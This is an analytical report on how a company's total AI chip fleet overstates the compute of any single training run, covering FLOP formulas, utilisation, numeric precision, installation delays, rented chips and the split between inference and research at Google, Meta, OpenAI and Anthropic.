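# How far a company's total AI chip fleet overstates the compute of any single training run

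## How a chip count becomes a limit on training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Few developers publish the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, calls such reporting "an unusual practice". Chip purchases are easier to trace, since chipmakers report their revenue and buyers often announce their data centres. From an estimate of how many chips a company owns, an outsider can work out the most arithmetic those chips could have done in a given time. If the company trained on its own hardware, no single model can have used more than that. Real runs use far less, because many of the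 chips are not yet installed, are serving users or running experiments, or are at other sites, and because a run lasts months rather than years.

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a modern AI model. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. The boundary of the category is somewhat unclear. For chips missing from an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory and support for the number formats used in AI training. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it owns. Rented chips need separate treatment because a developer can train on hardware listed in someone else's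 inventory.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Most estimates use Nvidia's H100 GPU as their standard of comparison. Its peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 teraFLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in training.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the next token better. In post-training, they turn the model into a usable product with examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program or a second model scores the attempts. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, whether for customers or for the company's own researchers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account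 for a minority of R&D compute spending*, define the final training run as the pre-training and post-training of one particular model. This excludes the experiments before it and models that are never released.

The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* define training compute slightly more broadly. A developer that trains on private synthetic data must also count the compute used to generate that data, including samples it discarded. It may leave out the compute used for safety tests and for experiments that improved the model only through what staff learned from them. A figure reported under EU rules can therefore exceed the compute of the final training run in the narrower sense.

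A developer can calculate its model's training compute from the number of active parameters and training tokens. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per active parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The parameter and token counts of the largest commercial models are usually secret, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware.

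Regulators have reason to compare a developer's chip inventory with its reported training compute, because some laws attach duties to models above a compute threshold and a developer near the line has a motive to report too little. Erben and colleagues suggest asking cloud companies for a customer's "compute budget", the summed peak performance of the customer's accelerators multiplied by the hours available and an assumed utilisation. They say this gives only an upper bound on a training run. Proposals for international agreements would also check how the chips were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements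 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses power meters and similar sensors that would estimate the total to which the declared uses must add up. Both proposals need access to the data centre. An outsider with only a chip count can estimate the total compute available, but not how it was divided among uses.

### The formula

The calculation is one multiplication:

**fleet bound = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

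Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The Commission recommends the same formula to developers who want to report a run from their hardware records. In one of its examples, 370,000 hours on H100s at 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilisation gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Applying the formula to every chip in the fleet, rather than to the chips and hours a run actually used, gives a ceiling on the run's compute instead of an estimate.

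A convenient unit is one H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A hundred thousand H100s would do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Over a full year, a single H100 would do about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP.

The choice of time window matters as much as the number of chips. The annual bound credits every chip the company owns with a whole year at 40% utilisation. It needs no knowledge of the run at all, which is its attraction. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months, so the annual bound is three to six times too generous on that ground alone. The matched bound is tighter: it takes only the chips the company owned at the time of the run, over the run's own duration, again at 40%. Dividing either bound by the compute the run used gives the overstatement factor, and when both figures refer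 to the same kind of chip at the same precision, it breaks down neatly:

**overstatement factor = (chips owned ÷ chips in the run) × (time in the bound ÷ length of the run) × (40% ÷ utilisation achieved)**

In the matched bound the middle term is one.

### Why chips run below their peak

Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed, according to Erben and colleagues. They give two main causes. Data has to travel between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits, which often finish before the next batch of numbers arrives. Some calculations also depend on the results of others, so parts of the chip sit idle until those results are ready. Spreading a model over thousands of chips adds traffic between them, and Pilz and colleagues point out that a system with poor networking can have a high theoretical speed but train slowly. Software also affects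 performance, and they cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite a higher theoretical speed.

During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that breakdowns reduced utilisation by only 1%.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the measure used here, also excludes some of the work the chips do. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. MFU counts this arithmetic only once, unlike hardware FLOP utilisation, a broader measure that includes the repeat. MFU is the right measure to compare with a reported figure, because the Commission also lets developers leave recomputation out of their totals.

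Reinforcement learning runs at even lower utilisation because much of it is inference. The model must generate attempts for a grader to score, and it generates them one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch every active parameter from memory. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in about two operations, so a chip generating a single text does about one operation per byte fetched. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second and, at its 16-bit peak, can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A chip generating a single text would therefore run at roughly a third of one percent of its peak. Developers recover much of the loss by generating many texts at once, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. The gain is limited because the chip must also fetch separate working data for each text.

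Nvidia's H20 chip illustrates how little raw arithmetic speed matters in such work. It has about a seventh of the H100's computational power, yet Pilz and colleagues report comparable inference performance on certain workloads, thanks to its high memory bandwidth.

Utilisation figures for reinforcement learning at large developers are scarce. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, a range they set low because the Chinese companies in their sample used H800s, which match the H100's peak performance but have slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix that describes their simulation, which suggests how uncertain the quantity is. At 5% utilisation, an H100 performs an eighth of the FLOP it would at the assumed 40%, so a model with heavy reinforcement learning can occupy many chips for a long time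 while its total training compute remains modest.

### Precision, and a factor of two

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with, meaning how many binary digits (bits) each one takes up. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice of precision to writing out a sum of money to the cent or rounding it to the nearest billion. AI training mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade, and has been shifting partly to 8-bit. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The H100, for example, peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit.

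Nvidia's own product page lists 1,979 for the 16-bit formats and 3,958 for the 8-bit ones, but these figures assume sparsity, in which half the parameters in each small group are zero and the chip skips them. Large training runs do not normally use sparsity. *H100*, a specification table from Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, lists values half as large without it. The same number, 1,979, is therefore the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, which makes the two easy to confuse.

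Most fleet estimates include the same factor of two. Companies own many kinds of accelerator, so analysts convert each into H100-equivalents (H100e) to compare them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the conversion on 8-bit speed, so Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, counts as about two-thirds of an H100, which runs at 1,979 teraFLOP/s. A fleet of a million H100e can therefore do about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit, but only half that in 16-bit if its chips share the H100's two-to-one ratio between the formats. Multiplying a published H100e count by the H100's 8-bit speed and comparing the result with a 16-bit training run doubles the apparent gap between fleet and run, even if no chips are idle.

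The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so two runs on the same chips for the same number of days can have totals that differ by up to a factor of two if one is in 16-bit and the other in 8-bit. The difference is usually smaller in practice because 8-bit training keeps some calculations at higher precision. Developers usually do not disclose which formats they used, so when a run's precision is unknown, it is prudent to calculate the bound for both. Over 90 days, the bound is 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 in 16-bit and 6.2 × 10²¹ in 8-bit.

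The ceiling assumes 40% utilisation, which is in the middle of the observed range, and a very well-tuned run could exceed that. An H100 at 60% utilisation in 8-bit would do 9.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, three times the standard unit. No run can exceed the full 8-bit peak for the whole period, which is about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per H100, or five times the unit. These differences matter little when the gap between fleet and run is fiftyfold, but they matter a good deal when a reported figure is just above the bound.

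### Two ways to split the gap

One way to explain the gap is to follow the chip-hours through the company. Some of the chips a company owns are still in transit, in storage or under assembly, so the first factor is the share installed. Of the installed chips, the company's AI developer gets only a part, because a firm like Google or Meta also has advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The developer divides its part between inference for users and research. Within research, the final training run competes with experiments, data generation and models that never come out. In short:

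**run's share of chip-hours = share installed × share available to the developer × share for research × share for the final run**

Epoch AI works through the first two of these steps for Google and Meta. Its estimates of the compute a developer "uses" count the chips available to that developer, including idle ones. An analyst who does the remaining steps must therefore account for idle hours in either the shares or the utilisation figure, but not both.

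The other method multiplies the number of chips in the run by the run's duration, then compares the result with the same product for the whole fleet over the full period. This method is much better when the developer has published the run's chip count and duration.

An invented company makes the relation between the two visible. It owns exactly one million H100s all year, and over the year it divides them like this:

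| Step | Share kept | Chips remaining, averaged over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | – | 1,000,000 |
| Installed | 80% | 800,000 |
| Available to the AI developer | 50% | 400,000 |
| Research rather than inference for users | 50% | 200,000 |
| Final training run | 10% | 20,000 |

The run uses 100,000 chips at one site (a tenth of the fleet) for 73 days (a fifth of the year). That is 7.3 million chip-days, or 2% of the fleet's total for the year, equivalent to 20,000 chips working all year. At 40% utilisation, the annual bound is 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the run uses 2.5 × 10²⁶, so the bound overstates the run's compute by a factor of 50.

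Multiplying every adjustment together understates the run. Suppose an analyst works down the table to 2%, then multiplies by a tenth because the largest site holds only a tenth of the fleet, and by a fifth because the run lasted only a fifth of the year. The result is 0.04% of the annual bound, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an overstatement factor of 2,500. Each adjustment sounds reasonable by itself, but the last two together shrink the estimate to a fiftieth of the run's true size, from 25 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to half of it.

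The error arises because the table already accounts for the site and the duration. The research pool averages 200,000 chips. The site holds half of them, and the run uses that half for a fifth of the year, which gives 10%, the last share in the table. An analyst may use the site and the duration in place of that 10%, but applying them on top of it counts the same reduction twice. Replacing the 10% is often sensible, since outsiders can sometimes find out both the site and the duration but can rarely see a company's internal allocations.

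The matched bound needs similar care. It already accounts for the run's duration, so its overstatement depends only on the number of chips. For the invented company, it covers a million chips for 73 days, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 10 times the compute of the run. If the company had owned 600,000 chips during the run and bought the rest later in the year, the matched bound would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the overstatement factor to 6. The annual bound on the year-end fleet would still be fifty times the run's compute.

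Utilisation affects the overstatement separately from the shares. If the run had achieved 30% utilisation instead of 40%, it would have used the same chip-hours but produced a quarter less compute, and the annual overstatement factor would be 67. Because utilisation varies, a share of chip-hours or spending can also differ from the share of FLOP. Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure money, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with failed jobs, debugging and pauses in between. If the invented company's experiments ran at 20% utilisation and its final run at 40%, the final run would take 10% of the research chip-hours but account for about 18% of the research FLOP.

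## From chips owned to chips a developer can use

The invented company had 80% of its chips installed and gave half of those to its AI developer. For real companies, outsiders have to estimate both shares, starting from a count of chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset on who holds the world's AI chips, relies mainly on the revenue reported by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs). Nvidia does not publish its sales to each buyer, but it has said that its five largest cloud customers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that share among the five using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

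"Owned" in this dataset therefore means sold, and a sold chip may not be running yet. A vendor books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a firm that assembles servers. The dataset may count a chip as Google's or Meta's while it is still at the assembler, before it has reached a data centre, been installed and been connected to power. No company's total includes Nvidia's undelivered inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

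Epoch counts some companies' chips differently. For xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX has since acquired and renamed SpaceXAI, it counts capacity already operating in the company's data centres, so an analyst who discounts that figure for installation delays counts the delay twice. For Amazon's Trainium, Epoch uses company disclosures that could describe either sold or installed chips.

### The delay between sale and operation

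Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed evidence on the delay is lacking. The best-documented case is CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia GPUs and rents them out. In May 2025 it disclosed that installation took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it. In the *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described delivering more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to one customer "within weeks". Epoch takes this as a sign of faster installation and assumes that CoreWeave's delay fell from one quarter in early 2025 to 0.4 of a quarter, about five weeks, by the end of the year. On that assumption, CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and had 781,000 of them, or 92%, in operation.

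However, CoreWeave's two statements measure different intervals. The three months ran from the delivery of the hardware and the "weeks" from the day CoreWeave got access to the finished data centre, so servers could have been in storage long before that day. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Intrator said that electricity was plentiful and the bottleneck was the "powered shell", a building with its power supply ready to take servers. One outside developer had fallen behind schedule. The value of CoreWeave's infrastructure not yet in service rose by $2.8 billion in that quarter to $6.9 billion, and then to $9.4 billion by the end of December. CoreWeave planned to put only $6 billion to $7 billion of infrastructure into service over the following three months. It does not say how much of the $9.4 billion is chips, and some may be buildings, but the sum seems large for a backlog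 of only five weeks.

Sometimes a fault delays installations across the industry. Epoch cites reports that overheating in racks of Nvidia's GB200, one of the first Blackwell products, delayed many installations for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had already received the servers. Assuming a typical delay for that period would overestimate the number of running chips. Epoch argues that such bottlenecks eventually reduce sales, because buyers will not keep buying chips they cannot install, so healthy sales later suggest that the earlier chips went into service. Because this argument relies on later sales, it helps least with the most recent purchases, which are the most likely to be uninstalled.

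For Google and Meta, Epoch settles on a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter in the middle. Three months would be a minor matter for a fleet of stable size. AI fleets have grown so fast that a large part of each one is only a few months old. If a fleet grows by a factor *g* every year, and each chip takes *L* years to get from sale to operation, then the chips running today are the chips the company owned *L* years ago:

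**share running = g^(−L)**

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, if chips take one quarter to start running, 76% of the owned chips are running, and if they take two quarters, 58% are. Sales figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) give similar shares. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. The delay matters less when growth is slower. If the stock grew 20% a year, 96% of the owned chips would be running after a one-quarter delay.

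Real delays also vary from chip to chip, which makes the share of chips running higher than the average delay implies. Epoch imagines an extreme case in which a third of all chips go into service at once and the rest spend a year in storage. If the fleet triples annually, the chips that skip storage make up 33% of the fleet and those that have left storage another 22%, so 56% is running after rounding. Applying the average delay of eight months to every chip would give only 48%. For a ceiling on compute, it is therefore safer to assume a shorter delay.

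### Google and Meta

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover the steps from the chips Google and Meta own to the chips their AI labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, can use. The figures below are medians in millions of H100e, with 90% ranges in parentheses. They come from simulations, so multiplying through the steps does not reproduce them exactly.

| Company and date | Owned | Running | Available to its AI lab |
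|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2024 | 1.36 (1.09–1.71) | 0.96 (0.65–1.29) | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) |
| Google, end of 2025 | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 3.42 (2.62–4.55) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Meta, end of 2024 | 0.83 (0.66–1.05) | 0.56 (0.37–0.78) | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 1.72 (1.31–2.29) | 0.89 (0.53–1.52) |

At the end of 2025, DeepMind could use about 32% of the compute Google owned, and Meta's lab could use about 39% of Meta's. An upper bound based on Google's whole fleet is therefore about three times too high for DeepMind, even before accounting for how DeepMind used its chips. Counting only DeepMind's share lowers the 90-day bound for 16-bit training from 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming Google's chips slow down in 16-bit as much as the H100 does.

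The date matters nearly as much as the company. DeepMind's capacity almost quadrupled during 2025, so the end-of-2025 figure would greatly overstate the capacity available to a run that finished early that year.

About 3.7 million of Google's H100e are its own TPUs and 1.2 million are Nvidia chips. Epoch takes 69% of the total as running, which is close to the 72% that the formula gives for a one-quarter delay in a fleet that grew 3.7-fold in a year. It then splits the running chips between Google Cloud and the rest of the company, and estimates DeepMind's part of each:

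0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Only the even split with Cloud comes from Google. According to Epoch, Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Cloud in 2025 and just over half would in 2026. She did not specify whether she meant spending, electricity or computing power. Cloud's share could differ between these measures if, for instance, it holds more of the expensive Nvidia chips.

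DeepMind's 35% share of the Cloud half is a guess, with a range of 20% to 61%. Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies, but it also runs Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for business customers. Epoch doubts that running Gemini for these customers took more than a million H100e, because it believes that Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic probably ran all its inference on less than a million.

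The 57% for the other half is also a guess, and Epoch calls it perhaps the most uncertain input in the model. DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini share these chips with advertising, search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for an expense line it describes as mainly shared AI research. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's whole research and development budget of $19 billion, and Epoch takes it as weak evidence that DeepMind's research uses about a million H100e. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of all Google's compute. If Cloud gets half of Google's compute, only a tenth remains for consumer Gemini and every other internal use, so Epoch sees the two figures as in tension.

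Meta had no cloud business in 2025, but it used many of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Some of these systems are large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs that its AI lab could otherwise use.

Meta has not published how it divides its AI compute between recommenders and its AI lab. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders, rather than to generative AI. This leaves the recommenders' share of AI spending uncertain. In Epoch's example, if 51% of capital spending went to the core business and 30% of all capital spending had nothing to do with AI, recommenders might take only 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI part. Industry commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 thought that recommenders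 used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the compute Meta added that year to the AI lab. From this evidence, Epoch estimates the lab's share at a median of 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and describes the choice as "vibe-sy". With 1.72 million H100e in operation, uncertainty about that share alone puts the lab's compute anywhere from 0.57 million to 1.39 million H100e.

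### Developers that rent

For OpenAI and Anthropic, a count of owned chips understates the compute they can use. Both rent nearly all their hardware, mostly from large cloud companies, and Epoch AI's ownership data credits rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. An upper bound based only on the chips OpenAI and Anthropic own would be close to zero, far below the compute used to train models they have already released. A count of xAI's own chips would likewise have missed the 20,000 Oracle-owned H100s it used to train Grok 2.

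Ranking developers by the chips their companies own also puts them in the wrong order. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch estimates that its lab could use only about 1.0 million, including some 91,000 that Meta rented. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, which rents its chips, could use 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million). Microsoft and Amazon also own very large fleets, but their in-house labs appear to be less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumably use much less compute.

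Counting rented chips requires other evidence. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 in a data centre needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.3 million of them. Epoch's total is higher, at 1.74 million H100e, because it assumes that the power OpenAI added each year went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

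Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e. This agrees with the power-based estimate, which is reassuring because the two methods share few inputs. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its estimated 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain some of the difference. As a physical check, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user. Epoch estimates that Anthropic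 used 1.19 million H100e in total, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

These figures don't need the installation discount that Google's and Meta's fleets need, because the power and spending data describe capacity the developer could already use. Epoch applies the installation delay only to work out which chip generations were in OpenAI's mix.

Anthropic's owned fleet may not stay near zero. Broadcom reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic for Google's latest TPU and mentioned one gigawatt for 2026, which Epoch converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At about 2.3 H100e each, that would be about 1.4 million H100e. A bound based on owned chips would then look plausible for Anthropic but would omit everything it rents.

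### Chips that more than one company could claim

The number of chips a company owns can quickly diverge from the number its own developers can use, as happened at SpaceX. At the end of 2025 its two Colossus data centres near Memphis had about 554,000 H100e in operation, and Epoch assumes that xAI used all of them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. By the middle of the year SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e across the two sites, and Epoch estimates that around 1.1 million of these remained available to SpaceXAI. The true figure is lower if Anthropic was already using its part of Colossus 2.

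SpaceX also signed a $150 million-a-month contract with Reflection AI, a model developer, and a larger one with Google, which is to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch estimates that these GPUs provide about another 280,000 H100e. Google, probably the world's largest owner of AI chips, therefore rents chips from others as well as renting out its own.

An analyst who adds Colossus 1 to Anthropic's total without removing it from SpaceXAI's counts the same chips twice. Longer chains of contracts make this mistake easier. Microsoft rents some capacity from companies like CoreWeave and passes it on to its own customers, so a single GPU could appear in CoreWeave's owned fleet, Microsoft's cloud capacity and an AI developer's rented total. Legal ownership is little help in deciding which company's total should include a chip. Outside investors own part of Colossus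 2, for example, but Epoch assigns the site to xAI.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and the chips used for this inference could be counted toward either the cloud company or the developer. Epoch includes them in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. They made up roughly 10% of that total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran its models. It received 20% of the revenue until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and has received none since. Epoch leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total and estimates that they amount to at most about a quarter of OpenAI's own rented fleet.

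A limit on training depends less on the accounts than on whether the developer could have moved the chips to a training run. OpenAI could not reassign Microsoft's servers. Anthropic may not control the machines behind Amazon's service either, even though it pays for them. Removing that 10% would lower Anthropic's estimate to about 1.07 million H100e, a change much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

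### What takes the place of ownership

The number of chips in the fleet bound should therefore be the number under the developer's control:

**chips under control = owned chips in operation − chips rented out + chips rented in**

If a company has its own AI lab, a strict ceiling on the compute of one training run should include any chips the company could move from its other businesses to training. Google could train Gemini on chips that rank advertisements, if it accepted the loss of revenue, but not on chips it has leased to Anthropic. Epoch estimates that DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e, but Google could have given it more. Google's internal half (1.71 million) and DeepMind's part of the Cloud half (0.60 million) add up to about 2.3 million H100e that Google could have put into one run without taking chips from its cloud customers. The equivalent for Meta is about 1.8 million, although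 its lab probably had 1.0 million. The smaller numbers are better for judging how much compute a lab is likely to have had.

Control of a chip can also change during the year, so at any given moment each chip should count once, for the company that can decide what runs on it. Colossus 1 counts toward SpaceXAI's total for the first months of 2026 and toward Anthropic's from May, when the rental began, even though SpaceX owned it throughout.

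## How developers divide compute between users, experiments and final runs

A developer has to use some of its working chips to serve customers. Reported spending gives a rough split of compute for OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both went public in January 2026. These companies rent most of their hardware, so each activity's share of the compute bill is a fair guide to its share of chip-hours.

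| Developer and period | Research and development | Inference for users | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $7.5 billion | about $8.8 billion | 54% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

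Epoch AI compiled the 2024 figures for OpenAI and those for the other three companies. Research and development (R&D) includes inference that developers run for themselves, for example to generate training data.

OpenAI's split for 2025 is less certain than the table suggests. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) derives the $8.8 billion cost of running the models from revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%, which leaves about 67% of revenue as that cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the same margin and a fourfold rise in inference costs. The $7.5 billion for R&D is the rest of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill.

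Leaked accounts suggest a smaller share for inference. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion under research and development that year and $6.0 billion under cost of revenue, the accounting line for delivering a product. On those payments alone, inference would be 36% of the total, or less if cost of revenue includes the fifth of its revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft. These figures exclude what OpenAI paid other cloud companies. Sevilla and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI booked the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing in early 2025, but only $0.5 billion of the Microsoft payments had that label, so counting it as inference would raise the share only slightly. Epoch AI's roughly even split between R&D and inference is a sensible working figure, but inference could plausibly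 have taken as little as a third.

The Anthropic figures are based on projections from December 2025 that The Information reported. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. It also expected a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. Figures from Anthropic's later share prospectus support the table's total of $6.8 billion, as they imply about $7.3 billion for the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the prospectus, gives $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025, and its revenue figures leave about $2.0 billion of revenue for the last quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in that quarter was 0.69 times the cost of compute, so compute cost almost $3.0 billion.

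Anthropic's compute expense then grew to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra's figures do not separate training from inference, but they show that by the third quarter inference cost less relative to revenue than in 2025. At 2025's 40% gross margin, serving the quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue would have cost about $10.2 billion, but Anthropic spent only $9.9 billion on compute for all purposes. If the margin had risen to 70%, for example, serving customers would have cost $5.1 billion, or 52% of the quarter's compute spending.

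OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of that again went to serving users, $25 billion would be left for R&D, five times as much as in 2024.

MiniMax and Z.ai spent little on inference because they had few paying customers. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million, about a seventh of what it spent on R&D compute. The inference share depends on how successful a developer's products are. An analyst who applied OpenAI's even split to Z.ai would underestimate its research compute by nearly half.

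### Idle serving chips

People use AI models more at some hours than at others, and most expect an answer within seconds. A developer needs enough chips for the busiest hour, so some of its serving chips are underused at quieter times. Discounts can even out demand. Anthropic charges less for batches of requests that don't need an immediate response, and it can run these when other demand is low. Developers also contract for capacity before they have the customers to use it, so more chips sit idle if growth is slower than expected.

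The invented company from the first section had 400,000 chips available to its AI developer and used half of them to serve users. If average demand were 60% of the peak, about 80,000 of the 200,000 serving chips would be idle on average. If research could use half of that idle time, the research pool would grow from 200,000 chips to the equivalent of 240,000, a gain of a fifth.

Hardly any of that gain would go to pre-training. A pre-training run keeps thousands of closely connected chips working on one calculation for weeks, and using chips that were free only at night would mean stopping or reconfiguring the run twice a day. The hardware may also be unsuitable. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* explains that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents have different requirements for chips, software, networks, power and latency (the delay before a response).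 A data centre built for inference can work without the fast network between thousands of chips that pre-training needs.

Reinforcement learning is a better match for idle serving chips because each attempt at a task is a separate job that a few chips can do. A developer can also use the quiet hours to generate synthetic data, test models or run small experiments. Software that moves work between chips makes this easier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a system Anthropic spent years building to decide which work to run on which kind of chip across its cloud suppliers. Anthropic presents the system as a way to reduce costs and its dependence on any one supplier, but it could also help the company run research on idle serving chips.

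Spending figures may hide research run on chips that normally serve users. If a developer charges those chips to inference around the clock, its research budget omits the experiments it runs on them at night. Developers can also move chips from research to users when demand exceeds supply. Anthropic attributed its lower margin in the third quarter of 2026 mostly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which suggests that it had little spare compute at the time.

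The chips that serve free users are a larger reserve. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, or roughly a quarter of its total cloud spending. OpenAI could restrict free use for a few months and use those chips for research, though this would somewhat hurt its future business. A strict upper limit on training compute should therefore include the chips used to serve users.

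### OpenAI's research budget in 2024

Final training runs are only a small part of research. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years of accounts. Epoch assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which implies that it spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, usually rounded to $7 billion.

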